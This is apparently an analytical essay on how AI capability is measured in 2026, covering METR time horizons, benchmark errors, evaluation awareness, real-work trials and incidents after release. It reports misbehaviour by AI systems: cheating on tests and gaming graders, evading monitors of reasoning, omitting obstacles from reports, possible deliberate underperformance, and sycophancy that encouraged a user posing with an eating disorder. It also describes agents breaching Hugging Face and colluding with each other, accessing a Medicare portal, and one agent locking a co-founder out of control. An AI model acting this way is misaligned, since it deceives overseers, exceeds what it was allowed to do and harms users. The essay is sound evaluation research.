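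METR's standard method is to count cheating as failure, which is a sensible way to measure work that a user could accept. It can underestimate ability, because a model that takes a shortcut might have been able to solve the task properly. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the resulting estimate of 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos.

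Leaving out the dishonest attempts gives a fair estimate only if the model would have done about as well on those attempts as on the others. If Sol cheated mainly when it was stuck, most of those attempts would have failed without cheating, and 71 hours is too high. If it cheated because that was quicker, many would have succeeded anyway. The exclusions also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks most useful for the estimate, which is why the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

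The 270-hour figure partly reflects skill at finding hidden code and working out how to use it, which should concern anyone worried about an AI system escaping its restrictions. But the figure doesn't mean that Sol can do 270 hours of ordinary programming, because a customer's project has no hidden answer to extract. The figure is also far above the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. At four months per doubling, the choice of rule can change the figure by as much as a year and a half of progress would.

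METR believes that Sol's rate of cheating, too, can change with the prompts in the harness and the exact wording of the tasks. A tester could probably reduce cheating by stating the rules more clearly, but would then have to give earlier models the same instructions before comparing the results.

A model can game a test without breaking any explicit rule. thezvi thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, whether or not the user wants it. This is an impression from using the model and reading other people's reactions. If this is right, the model's score would be too high even though a reviewer looking for exploits would find none.

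### Worn-out and faulty questions

When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated.

The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026, Epoch published a revision that addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. If 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a model that scored 5% would have scored about 9% on the sound ones. The corrections therefore explain very little of the rise to 97.6%.

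Errors in the answer key matter much more for recent comparisons. On a set of 43 problems, each one is worth 2.3 percentage points, so when two models have solved nearly everything, a single wrong answer in the key can decide which comes first. With an error rate of 42%, the original test could not have reliably separated two very strong models, however many times Epoch ran it.

SWE-bench Verified had similar faults. It consists of 500 problems from real software projects, and a model solves a problem if its change to the code passes hidden tests. Human reviewers had already screened the problems, hence the name. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions.

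That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. If the faulty tests rejected every honest solution, a perfect programmer would score at most 84%. But some correct solutions would pass by luck, so the true limit is probably higher.

OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. The two faults make each other worse. For example, a programmer working from the description may write a correct solution that fails because the hidden test expects a particular function name, but a model that remembers the original solution can supply that name. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may therefore reflect better memory more than better programming. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

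Errors like these are hard to avoid on difficult tests. Few people can check a research-level answer, so mistakes survive longer than they would in a school exam. These errors do little harm while models score 5%, because hardly any model solves the affected questions correctly.

### Replacing the tests can reorder the models

When a benchmark is no longer useful, the organisation that runs it can replace it, but the new scores may not be comparable with the old ones. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied at 53 on version 4.3 of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. On version 5, Astra scored about 57 and Fable about 49, although neither model had changed. The gap appeared because Artificial Analysis had changed the mix of tasks.

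This makes it difficult to continue a trend across the two versions. Converting old scores to new ones using a model that has both gives different results depending on the model. Astra gained four points in the change, so using it would add four to every old score, whereas using Fable, which lost four, would subtract four. The two conversions differ by eight points, which is more than most new models gain over their predecessors.

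Comparing scores from different versions of the tests can also shrink or inflate an improvement. Fable 5.2 scored 65 on version 5, which is 12 points above Fable 5.1's score of 53 on an earlier version but about 16 points above Fable 5.1's score on version 5. The second comparison is the right one, and it is possible only because Artificial Analysis ran the new tests on the older model. Small revisions continue, and OpenAI's launch charts for GPT-6.2 already used version 5.0.1.

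The Epoch Capabilities Index works better with changes of this kind because models don't all have to be run on the same tests. It still needs models with results on both old and new benchmarks. If different models fare as differently as Astra and Fable did, a single capability score hides real conflicts between test results.

Version 5 may be a better guide than the previous version to the work people want done in late 2026. But a buyer who relied on the tie to choose between Astra and Fable in September had no reason to expect that Version 5 would score them so far apart.

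### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is in a test. Artificial scenarios often contain clues, such as a company with a generic name, a computer with very few files, or a password left where a dishonest employee would look for it. A model may also have read descriptions of similar tests in its training data. A capable model can hardly avoid noticing some of these signs, and doing so is not misconduct. It becomes a problem if the model behaves better when it thinks someone is watching.

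Suppose that a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and otherwise behaves as it would in real use. Then

rate of bad behaviour in tests = rate in real use × (1 − share of tests recognised)

Suppose a system misbehaves in 1% of real tasks but behaves well whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of tests, testers will see bad behaviour in only 0.1% of runs. If it recognises every test, they will see none, however often it misbehaves in real tasks.

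For the same reason, a result with no failures is weaker evidence than it appears. If a model recognised 270 of 300 failure-free runs as tests, only the other 30 are informative about its ordinary behaviour, and the upper limit on its failure rate rises from about 1% to about 10%.

To make this correction, the tester has to know how many tests the model recognised. The model's written reasoning shows only some of them, since a model can recognise a test without writing about it. OpenAI's check, which excludes tasks on which a model mentions being tested, is useful but misses these cases.

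thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's system card as reporting more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. The new model was also better at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests. On most tests of whether it followed its developer's intentions, it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra, but it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports.

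thezvi reads the similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground. There is something to this. If GPT-6 Astra recognised half of the tests and its successor recognised three quarters, the same observed rate of bad behaviour would mean that the real rate had doubled. Those shares are invented, however, and the argument assumes that recognition improves the model's behaviour. If it makes no difference, the two sets of scores are comparable after all. More signs of awareness could also mean that the new model writes about its suspicions more often, without having more of them.

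thezvi goes further and says it is safe to assume that, unless OpenAI changes course, future versions will always know when they are in a test. Two models are a thin basis for "always". But OpenAI can't rely on the opposite assumption either, and the safer course is to treat good behaviour in obvious tests as weak evidence.

Bad behaviour is usually more informative than good behaviour. A model that wanted to impress its testers would have had good reason to mention the obstacles it had met, so the omissions in GPT-6.2 Astra's reports are probably not an attempt to look good. The main exception, which AISI's simulated audit of GPT-6 Astra raised, is a model that does harm because it believes the situation is fake.

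A model's awareness of being tested can also affect measurements of its ability. GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly lower than its predecessor on some biology tests, and thezvi worried that it might have underperformed on purpose. A small drop also has many ordinary explanations, such as chance or a change in training, and it's impossible to tell from the scores alone which explanation is right.

A tester can check whether a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour by running the same scenario in a more realistic and a less realistic form. If the model behaves equally well in both, that awareness probably has little effect on that behaviour. If it behaves worse in the more realistic version, the better result from the less realistic one is misleading. The comparison depends on how convincing the more realistic version is, and a strong model may recognise that as a test too.

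### Possible remedies

Keeping tasks private is probably the most useful protection against leaks, but testers still have to send the questions to whoever runs the model. When METR tests open models on its private tasks, it uses only providers that agree not to retain the data. Privacy doesn't stop a model from exploiting a bug during the test, and a private scenario can look just as artificial as a published one.

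Reading the record of each attempt is a better defence against cheating. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious attempts, and several people review the flagged ones before it settles the scores. This worked for GPT-5.6 Sol to the extent that METR found a great deal of cheating and could calculate how much it mattered.

A model can score higher by hiding its cheating, because METR's standard rule counts cheating as failure if reviewers notice it but as success if they don't. If Sol had concealed every attempt to cheat, its published horizon could have been over 270 hours instead of 11.3. Reviewers can reduce this risk by examining the model's actions, such as which files it opened, as well as its stated reasons. Designers can also fix the bugs a model has found, then retest it and its predecessor.

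Harder tasks let a test measure more capable systems, but they are expensive. To get two human completion times for each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours, METR would need 3,200 hours of skilled work. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR assumed a rate of $150 an hour for such people in another study. At that rate, the human times alone would cost $480,000, even if everyone succeeded at the first attempt. Building and checking the tasks would add to the cost.

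Raising the suite's reliable limit from 16 hours to 32 would keep it useful for only one more doubling, about four months at the recent pace. The next doubling would need 6,400 hours of human work for the same number of tasks. METR can save money by estimating how long people would take, but errors in the estimates would carry over into the time horizons.

The time people need to attempt the tasks eventually becomes a constraint as well. If horizons continued to double every 3.6 months from about 40 hours in September 2026, they would reach four months of full-time work around the end of 2027. One person's attempt at a task that long would take longer than the next doubling.

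One way around the ceiling is to measure how much a result improves instead of marking a task as passed or failed. METR compares how much improvement a person and an AI agent can each achieve for the same money, counting labour, computing power and the cost of running the model. Agents tend to be better value on small budgets and people on large ones. METR calls the budget at which they do equally well the "expenditure horizon".

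METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Volunteers had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR estimated that a further 1% improvement took a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500. It then gave six models up to $10,000 per attempt. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 improved the time by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. The estimated expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

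A test like this can still measure stronger models because no model can reach full marks. The human baseline comes only from interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates of the work behind each improvement, and METR calls the $2,500 figure very uncertain. If each 1% improvement actually cost people twice as much, the same results would give GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 longer horizons.

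## Do higher scores carry over to real work?

The most direct way to find out whether a new model is more useful than an older one is to give both the same work and compare the results. In the comparisons made in 2026, the newer model usually did better, but its advantage varied widely with the kind of work.

### One research task, two models

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script (a program that trains an existing model further) run faster. Those with Fable 5 matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour results in about 4.4 hours, which means they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

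The design uses random assignment and a fixed task to avoid two problems that affect most workplace comparisons. The most enthusiastic users tend to switch to a new model first, and people give a better model different work.

The speed-up is smaller than one might have expected from the benchmarks. Fable 5 scores about 7.5 points higher than Opus 4.6 on the ECI, so if five points double the time horizon, Fable's should be about 2.8 times as long. The speed-up doesn't have to match the increase in time horizon, because a time horizon describes what a model can do alone, while people working with a model also spend time reading its output and deciding what to try next.

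A single task is limited evidence of how much other people would gain, and this one suits AI models well because a participant can measure every improvement by running the script. The timing covered only active human work, so the 1.8 figure may also leave out differences in computing costs or in how long the models ran unattended.

Earlier trials, which compared work with and without AI, show how much such results can vary. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 6% speed-up overall, but 25% for the developer who appeared to benefit most. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* concluded that repeated trials could plausibly find anything from a 55% cut in working time to a 193% increase, even with no change in the AI.

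### Work that a client or employer would accept

The Remote Labor Index covers a much wider range of work. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, including architectural drawings, video, data analysis and web apps. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's. A project counts as a success only if a reasonable client would accept the agent's version.

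The projects involve a median of 11.5 hours of professional work and a mean of 28.9, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet. The article also reports that longer projects were not reliably harder for AI across these fields, although time horizons are based on the assumption that longer tasks are harder.

The table combines results from The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, El País' *Cómo evaluar una IA para delegar tareas en empresas de software* and 新智元. Most of the project counts are calculated from the published percentages.

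| Model or agent | Results from | Projects accepted | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 6 of 240 | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 15 of 240 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 20 of 240 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 35 of 218 | 16.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 51 of 240 | 21.25% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 99 of 240 | 41.25% |

Fable 5 has only 218 results because US government restrictions interrupted its evaluation. Even if it had failed all 22 missing projects, its success rate would have been 14.6%. Its lead over Opus 4.8 is about two and a half standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Opus 4.8's lead over GPT-5.5 is less than one standard error.

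Fable 5 also had a larger budget, up to $150 per project against $50 for the other models in July, because its tokens cost more. In the harness, one agent did the work and another criticised it, and the revisions continued until the critic approved the work or the budget ran out. If Fable's tokens cost less than three times as much as Opus 4.8's, its budget would allow more revisions. The harness was also new, so the rise from 2.5% to 16.1% doesn't come only from better models.

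A model that completes twice as many jobs isn't necessarily cheaper per completed job. The projects were worth about $600 on average. If every attempt had used its full budget, each accepted project would have cost about $600 with Opus 4.8 and $930 with Fable 5, though actual spending may have been lower.

Human evaluators were essential. An AI judge ranked the models correctly but overestimated Opus 4.8's success rate by a factor of about two and a half and GPT-5.5's by a factor of almost three. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building. The 3D model it was supposed to show remained flawed, which a judge could notice only by opening the 3D file.

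A high score on a broad index did not guarantee success on these projects. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest ECI score when Google released it in November 2025, but it completed only three of them (1.25%), far fewer than a buyer relying on that score would have expected. Older systems had done better. Counts this small are noisy, though, and Gemini may have been run in a weaker harness.

Epoch AI ran a similar test on its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models by the standards they would apply to an employee. The October round covered six models and 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average.

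A system that meets 65% of the requirements may complete fewer than 65% of the tasks, because one missed requirement can spoil the rest of the work. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

In November, Hong tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models, and none met the employee standard. The result comes from a few tasks at one research organisation. Epoch had also dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. If Epoch had kept it with a score of 100%, and all tasks counted equally, the October average would have been about 68%. When testers drop tasks that models have mastered, models will keep falling short on the test even as they take over more of the work.

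### Success rates inside OpenAI

Companies that build models can also track how their own staff use them. In November, OpenAI published estimates of how often agents completed research tasks on their own.

| Estimated human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates also varied by type of task. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run a finished model for users (inference).

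These are real tasks from people's jobs, but nobody held the tasks constant, and researchers may delegate different work as agents improve. For two kinds of work, the overall success rate is

overall success = share of A × success on A + share of B × success on B

The table below assumes that researchers delegate only monitoring and inference code. The first row uses OpenAI's success rates for the two, and the other rows show how a different mix could change the overall success rate.

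| Situation | Share that is monitoring | Success on monitoring | Success on inference code | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 79% | 25% | 52% |
| Same agents, more monitoring | 80% | 79% | 25% | 68% |
| Better agents, more inference code | 20% | 85% | 35% | 45% |

In the second row, overall success rises by 16 points even though the agents are no better. In the third row, the agents improve at both kinds of work, but overall success falls because researchers trust them with harder tasks.

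Grouping tasks by length partly solves this problem, but the mix of tasks can still change within each group. It probably did, since OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day in October, 62% more than in September. Heavier use could lower the success rate if researchers delegated harder tasks, or raise it if they delegated more routine ones. OpenAI could check the effect by recalculating October's success rate with March's mix of tasks. The rise from 23% to 46% is large enough that agents very probably improved, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

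### How far do benchmark horizons exceed real ones?

In November, Ramez Naam used the OpenAI data and similar figures from Google to argue that benchmarks badly exaggerate what agents can do. He estimated that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The task lengths he inferred from ECI scores were about nine hours and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long. He also argued that the gap was widening.

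The size of the gap depends partly on how Naam converted ECI scores into hours. Claude Opus 4.6 has an ECI score of 155 and an 80% horizon of a little over an hour. GPT-6 Astra scores 11 points more, so at five points per doubling its horizon would be about five hours, or nearly 20 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. If a doubling took four points, the gap would be about 27 times, and if it took six, the gap would still be large, at about 14 times. Naam's figure of 33 times is therefore somewhat high for Astra, although OpenAI's researchers may have had stronger unreleased models by October.

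Some of that gap comes from what counts as an hour of work. METR bases its task times on skilled people who are new to the problem, and Naam reports an estimate that an expert in the exact field could be as much as ten times faster. OpenAI's estimates may assume someone who already knows the company's code. If so, a task that OpenAI rates at one hour could take up to ten hours on METR's scale. A full tenfold difference would shrink Naam's 33-fold gap to about threefold. METR's tasks are also tidier than office work, which could explain much of the rest.

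The choice of an 80% success rate also matters, because some tasks that researchers delegate are ambiguous or impossible, or fail when a tool breaks. If 20% of tasks couldn't be completed for these reasons, even a perfect agent could not exceed 80%, and its 80% horizon would be close to zero. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for these problems and says the remaining uncertainty doesn't change his main conclusions much.

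We can roughly check his claim that the gap is widening by drawing METR's curve through OpenAI's two published success rates for each month. We place these rates at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints of the two groups on a logarithmic scale.

| Horizon implied by OpenAI's success rates | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 2.6-fold |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

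A benchmark horizon that doubled every four months would have grown 3.4-fold over the same period. By this estimate, the gap widened by a factor of about 1.3 at 50% success and 2.6 at 80%. Naam appears to be right that the gap is widening, but it is widening slowly at 50% success.

The 80% row is much less reliable, because it relies on extending the curve to tasks far shorter than two hours. It is also sensitive to the share of tasks that are impossible. If 10% were impossible in both months, the October horizon for the remaining tasks would be 26 minutes instead of 16, and it would have grown 1.7-fold since March.

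A gap of fixed size would matter less than it seems, as Naam accepts, because exponential growth soon closes it. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If the horizon doubled every four months, agents would reach today's benchmark horizon in real work after about 20 months. This would take about 25 months at the growth rate implied by the 50% row, and nearly eight years at the rate implied by the 80% row. The growth rate on real work therefore matters more than the size of the gap, but it can't be established from seven months of data from one company with a changing mix of tasks. Google's figures cover only one period, so they can't show a growth rate.

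### What a lead is worth to a user

A higher benchmark score matters most for jobs that the older model sometimes completes and sometimes fails. On the Remote Labor Index, the odds of success were about 2.6 times as high for Fable 5.2 as for Opus 5.5. If the same ratio applied to every job, Fable would succeed 72% of the time on a job where Opus succeeds 50% of the time. The success rate would rise only from 95% to 98% on a job that Opus almost always completes, and only from 2% to 5% on one that it rarely completes.

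GPT-6.2 Astra scores four points higher than Opus 5.5 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, but the blogger Zvi writes in *AI #197* that he kept using Opus for most of his work. He found Astra more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in many ways. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, he expects that Fable 5.2 won't be noticeably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes, but he recommends it for difficult, complex or long tasks.

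A model's lead varies with the type of work. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports a large lead for Fable 5 on the company's software engineering benchmark, but small gains on its tests of other professional work. Fable 5 scored 3.4 points higher than Opus 4.8 on corporate law and 1.4 points higher on investment banking. Gemini 3.5 Flash beat both models by about nine points or more in banking and came first in management consulting.

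Journal du Net's *Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2* shows a similar spread in Fable 5.2's lead over Opus 5.5, which is 15.9 points on scientific research tasks but only 2.1 on a test of operating a computer. Journal du Net also reports that a team of 1,000 Fable agents produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, while Opus had completed 26% of one after 18 hours. At that pace, Opus would have reached about 43% in 30 hours.

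A successor's lead is most likely to carry over to programming, mathematics and optimisation, where the goal is clear and a program can check the result. Even in these fields, whether a model beats experts depends on which experts it is compared with. El País reports that in METR's November tests, leading models usually matched or beat the specialists METR had recruited. But when METR compared the models with entrants in large competitions, people still held the best records in two groups of tests.

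A benchmark lead is a much weaker guide to performance in design, research planning and other work that depends on judgement. Hong and colleagues found that models did worse on these open-ended tasks than on coding and data analysis. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that required conversations with the client or long follow-up, so even Fable 5.2's 41% applies only to jobs with a finished brief.

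The value of a better model also depends on how long its work takes to check. If a failed attempt is worthless, the average time saved per task is

time saved = chance of success × time the task takes a person − time spent checking

If a task takes three hours to do and half an hour to check, delegating it to an agent would save about 11 minutes on average at OpenAI's March success rate of 23%, and about 53 minutes at its October rate of 46%. Doubling the success rate more than quadruples the time saved. If checking took an hour, delegating the task would have wasted about 19 minutes in March and saved about 23 in October. This helps to explain why OpenAI's researchers value agents that still fail on most of the longer tasks. The median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power to keep their coding agents for three months or, in a separate question, 40% of its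 staff.

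## Which strengths and failures come to light only after release?

A chatbot with a billion weekly users has millions of conversations an hour, far more than any developer tests before release. Users therefore discover many of a new model's rarer failures, and some of its abilities, before the developer does.

### Failures too rare for a test

A model that passes all 3,000 of its tests could still fail in about one conversation in 1,000, because passing n tests in a row is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3/n.

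If 1.2 billion people each had one conversation with the model every week, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 1.2 million failed conversations a week. A rate of one in a million would still mean 1,200, and 3,000 tests would have only a 0.3% chance of finding any. A developer would need about three million clean tests to rule out a rate above one in a million. Whether 1,200 failures a week are tolerable depends on the harm they could do, which ranges from the nuisance of a wrong cooking time to a death caused by working instructions for a poison.

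This arithmetic applies only if the tests resemble real use. Six days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that observing no failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

A small test can reveal more if the tester measures how close the model came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the chance that each test query would produce a harmful answer, even when the model answered safely the first time. One way to do this is to ask the same question 100 times and count the harmful answers. For most of their experiments, they used a method that needs less computation. They calculated from the model's word probabilities how likely it was to write one particular harmful answer.

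Most of the risk comes from a few unusually effective queries, so they took the ten riskiest in the test and extended the trend to rarer ones. If Q(n) is the chance of a harmful answer that only one query in n exceeds, the trend is

log(−log Q(n)) = constant − k × log n

The forecast assumes that −log Q(n) shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the worst query in 100 produces a harmful answer once in a million attempts, and the worst in 1,000 does so once in 10,000 attempts. In base 10, −log Q(n) has fallen from 6 to 4, or by a third, so the forecast is that it will fall by another third with each further tenfold increase in n.

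| Number of queries | Exponent | Chance that the worst query produces a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | about 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | about 1 in 15 |

A tester who asked 1,000 such questions once each would almost certainly see no harmful answers, yet the trend would already point to trouble.

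Jones and colleagues tested the method on questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If that average covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. Most of these errors concerned tiny probabilities, so the average absolute error was below two percentage points.

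The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the test queries. Underestimating the risk is worse than overestimating it because it could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

The experiments covered scale increases of up to 1,000-fold. Going from 3,000 tests to 1.2 billion conversations is a 400,000-fold increase, and nobody has checked whether the trend holds that far. Jones and colleagues also drew their test and "deployment" queries from the same source. Real attackers change their questions when they learn what works, and ordinary users find new uses for a new model, so the forecast could be much too low.

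It also works only for failures that someone has thought to define. When OpenAI released an update in April 2025, none of its launch tests measured the update's main fault.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished rolling out the update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on Friday 25 April, and users soon complained that ChatGPT had become absurdly flattering. It also endorsed people's doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes how ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger when a user who pretended to have an eating disorder asked for them.

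OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. The update did well on the company's automated tests and in an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small group of users trying the new version with those of users who had the old one. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were mainly worried about tone and style, and nobody specifically flagged flattery. OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but hadn't turned that work into a launch test. The company gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' concerns and released the update.

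The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change trained the model to give answers that earned a thumbs-up from users. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main training signal that had limited flattery. It had first said that it focused too much on short-term feedback, in an explanation reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025).

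If so, the same bias toward flattery affected both the training and the A/B test, because people tend to like answers that agree with them. A larger A/B test would only have made OpenAI more confident in a bad update. If 55% of users prefer the flattering version, for example, that result could easily be chance after 100 comparisons, but the preference would be beyond doubt after 10,000.

By Sunday, two days after the full release, OpenAI could see something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

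OpenAI then added tests for flattery to its launch process. It promised to treat problems with honesty, reliability and personality as reasons to stop a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to publish known limitations with smaller updates, since it hadn't announced this update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. It planned to let volunteers try some models in an early "alpha" phase.

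A flattery test will catch flattery, but the next fault may be something else. OpenAI's promise to give more weight to its expert testers' judgement is more useful, because people can notice a problem that has no test yet. But if testers feel uneasy about half of all updates and most of those turn out fine, OpenAI would block many good updates to stop one bad one. OpenAI didn't say how often its testers had raised false alarms.

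### What users made of GPT-6.2 Astra

GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November 2026 with record scores. It was the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with its reasoning kept between moves. Under the stricter Standard harness, it scored 70.3%, up from 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra. On Ember-0, a robotics benchmark, it scored 41%, about double the previous best. thezvi collected these results along with users' reactions and found that people working on hard mathematics were often delighted. One said the model had finished a project he had spent two months on with Claude Opus 5.5.

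But most of the reactions he collected were negative. Users complained that Astra misunderstood what they wanted or stopped before finishing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted at launch that the company had more work to do on making its models "nice to work with".

The most useful complaint came from Every, a newsletter company with a 30-person team that tries new models on its own work before release. Every called GPT-6.2 Astra a step back for writing and said the model stopped too soon when building complete programs. Nobody who tried the model switched back to it. The team had liked GPT-6 Astra in September. Katie Parrott reported that GPT-6 Astra had drafted Every's review of it in one attempt, and that her colleague Dan Shipper had thought she wrote the draft herself.

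This is better evidence than most launch reactions, because the same people used both models for similar work. But they knew which model they were using, and they may have tried a version without the last-minute improvements that OpenAI says some reviewers did not have. Opinions of the writing also differ. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted by thezvi, asked several models to continue obscure detective novels and called Astra the "runaway winner" on the prose, though it is unclear which version of Astra she meant.

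The complaint about stopping early has independent support. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that OpenAI's own guide warns developers that the model may suggest a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. The guide recommends telling it to make reasonable, reversible assumptions and keep going. In Tom's Guide's *I tested ChatGPT's new GPT-6.2 Astra with one prompt*, the reviewer similarly told Astra to ask no follow-up questions and make its own design decisions, and she got a family-planning website that she said she would use. Adding an instruction like this might have helped some of the disappointed users.

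Asking permission before acting can also be a strength. On one part of GDPx, a benchmark of professional work, Astra scored 37.6%, against 9.3% for the next-best model, partly because it asked first in healthcare and insurance tasks. An insurer may want an agent to pause for approval, even though the pause annoys a programmer who left it running overnight.

### How much can complaints show?

People who are annoyed with a model may be more likely to post about it. Suppose that 10% of users have a bad experience and the rest are satisfied. If 5% of the dissatisfied users and 0.5% of the satisfied users post, complaints will make up 53% of the posts. Most reactions to Astra were negative, but that could happen whether most users liked or disliked it.

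When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, users criticised its short answers and cold tone, and some threatened to cancel their subscriptions. But according to Mint's *'We totally screwed up'*, Altman said that traffic from outside developers had doubled within 48 hours and that use of the ChatGPT app was at a record high.

The usage figures were also not a reliable measure of whether people preferred GPT-5. OpenAI had removed the older models from ChatGPT, so someone who preferred GPT-4o could only use GPT-5 or leave, and any big launch attracts curious people. OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's Rocky GPT-5 Rollout Shows Struggle to Remain Undisputed AI Leader* describes a communications worker who repeated an old prompt about finding new clients. GPT-4 had emphasised building relationships, while GPT-5 gave her a checklist. OpenAI's launch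 claims about coding and reasoning didn't cover the strength she had found useful in the older model.

Complaints are much better at showing that a failure is possible than at showing how common it is. One saved conversation can establish that the failure can happen, and a developer can then build a test to measure how often it does. A change in a regular reviewer's reaction is also informative, because the reviewer's habits stay roughly the same from one launch to the next. For example, thezvi had never seen Every so negative about a frontier model.

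### Incidents that took days or weeks to discover

The person who receives a flattering answer can at least see it, but an agent can do harm on a computer that neither its user nor its developer is watching.

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, unreleased OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face made the breach public on 16 July. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout* reports that OpenAI learned of the breach only after that. On 20 July, OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible.

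METR's investigation in August found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. So much communication gave plenty of warning, but nobody at OpenAI acted on it in time.

Another incident took longer to come to light. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, but OpenAI didn't learn of it until August.

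Slow discovery makes the safety record of a new system look better than it is. On average,

incidents not yet discovered = new incidents per week × weeks needed to discover one

If agents cause one incident every two weeks and each takes six weeks to discover, about three are undiscovered at any time. The newest model also has the shortest record, so it can look safer than its predecessor just because people have had less time to find out what it did.

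Some incidents happen only in a customer's own set-up. thezvi quotes Sy Campos, whose company was running a group of agents together. Campos says a co-founder asked about reproducing an old software vulnerability for a product test, and content filters stopped the lead agent. A GPT-6.2 Astra agent then took over the group, froze the lead agent and locked the co-founder out of his main means of controlling it. If the company's own account is right, a safeguard that works well in an ordinary chat helped cause a failure that tests of Astra alone would have missed.

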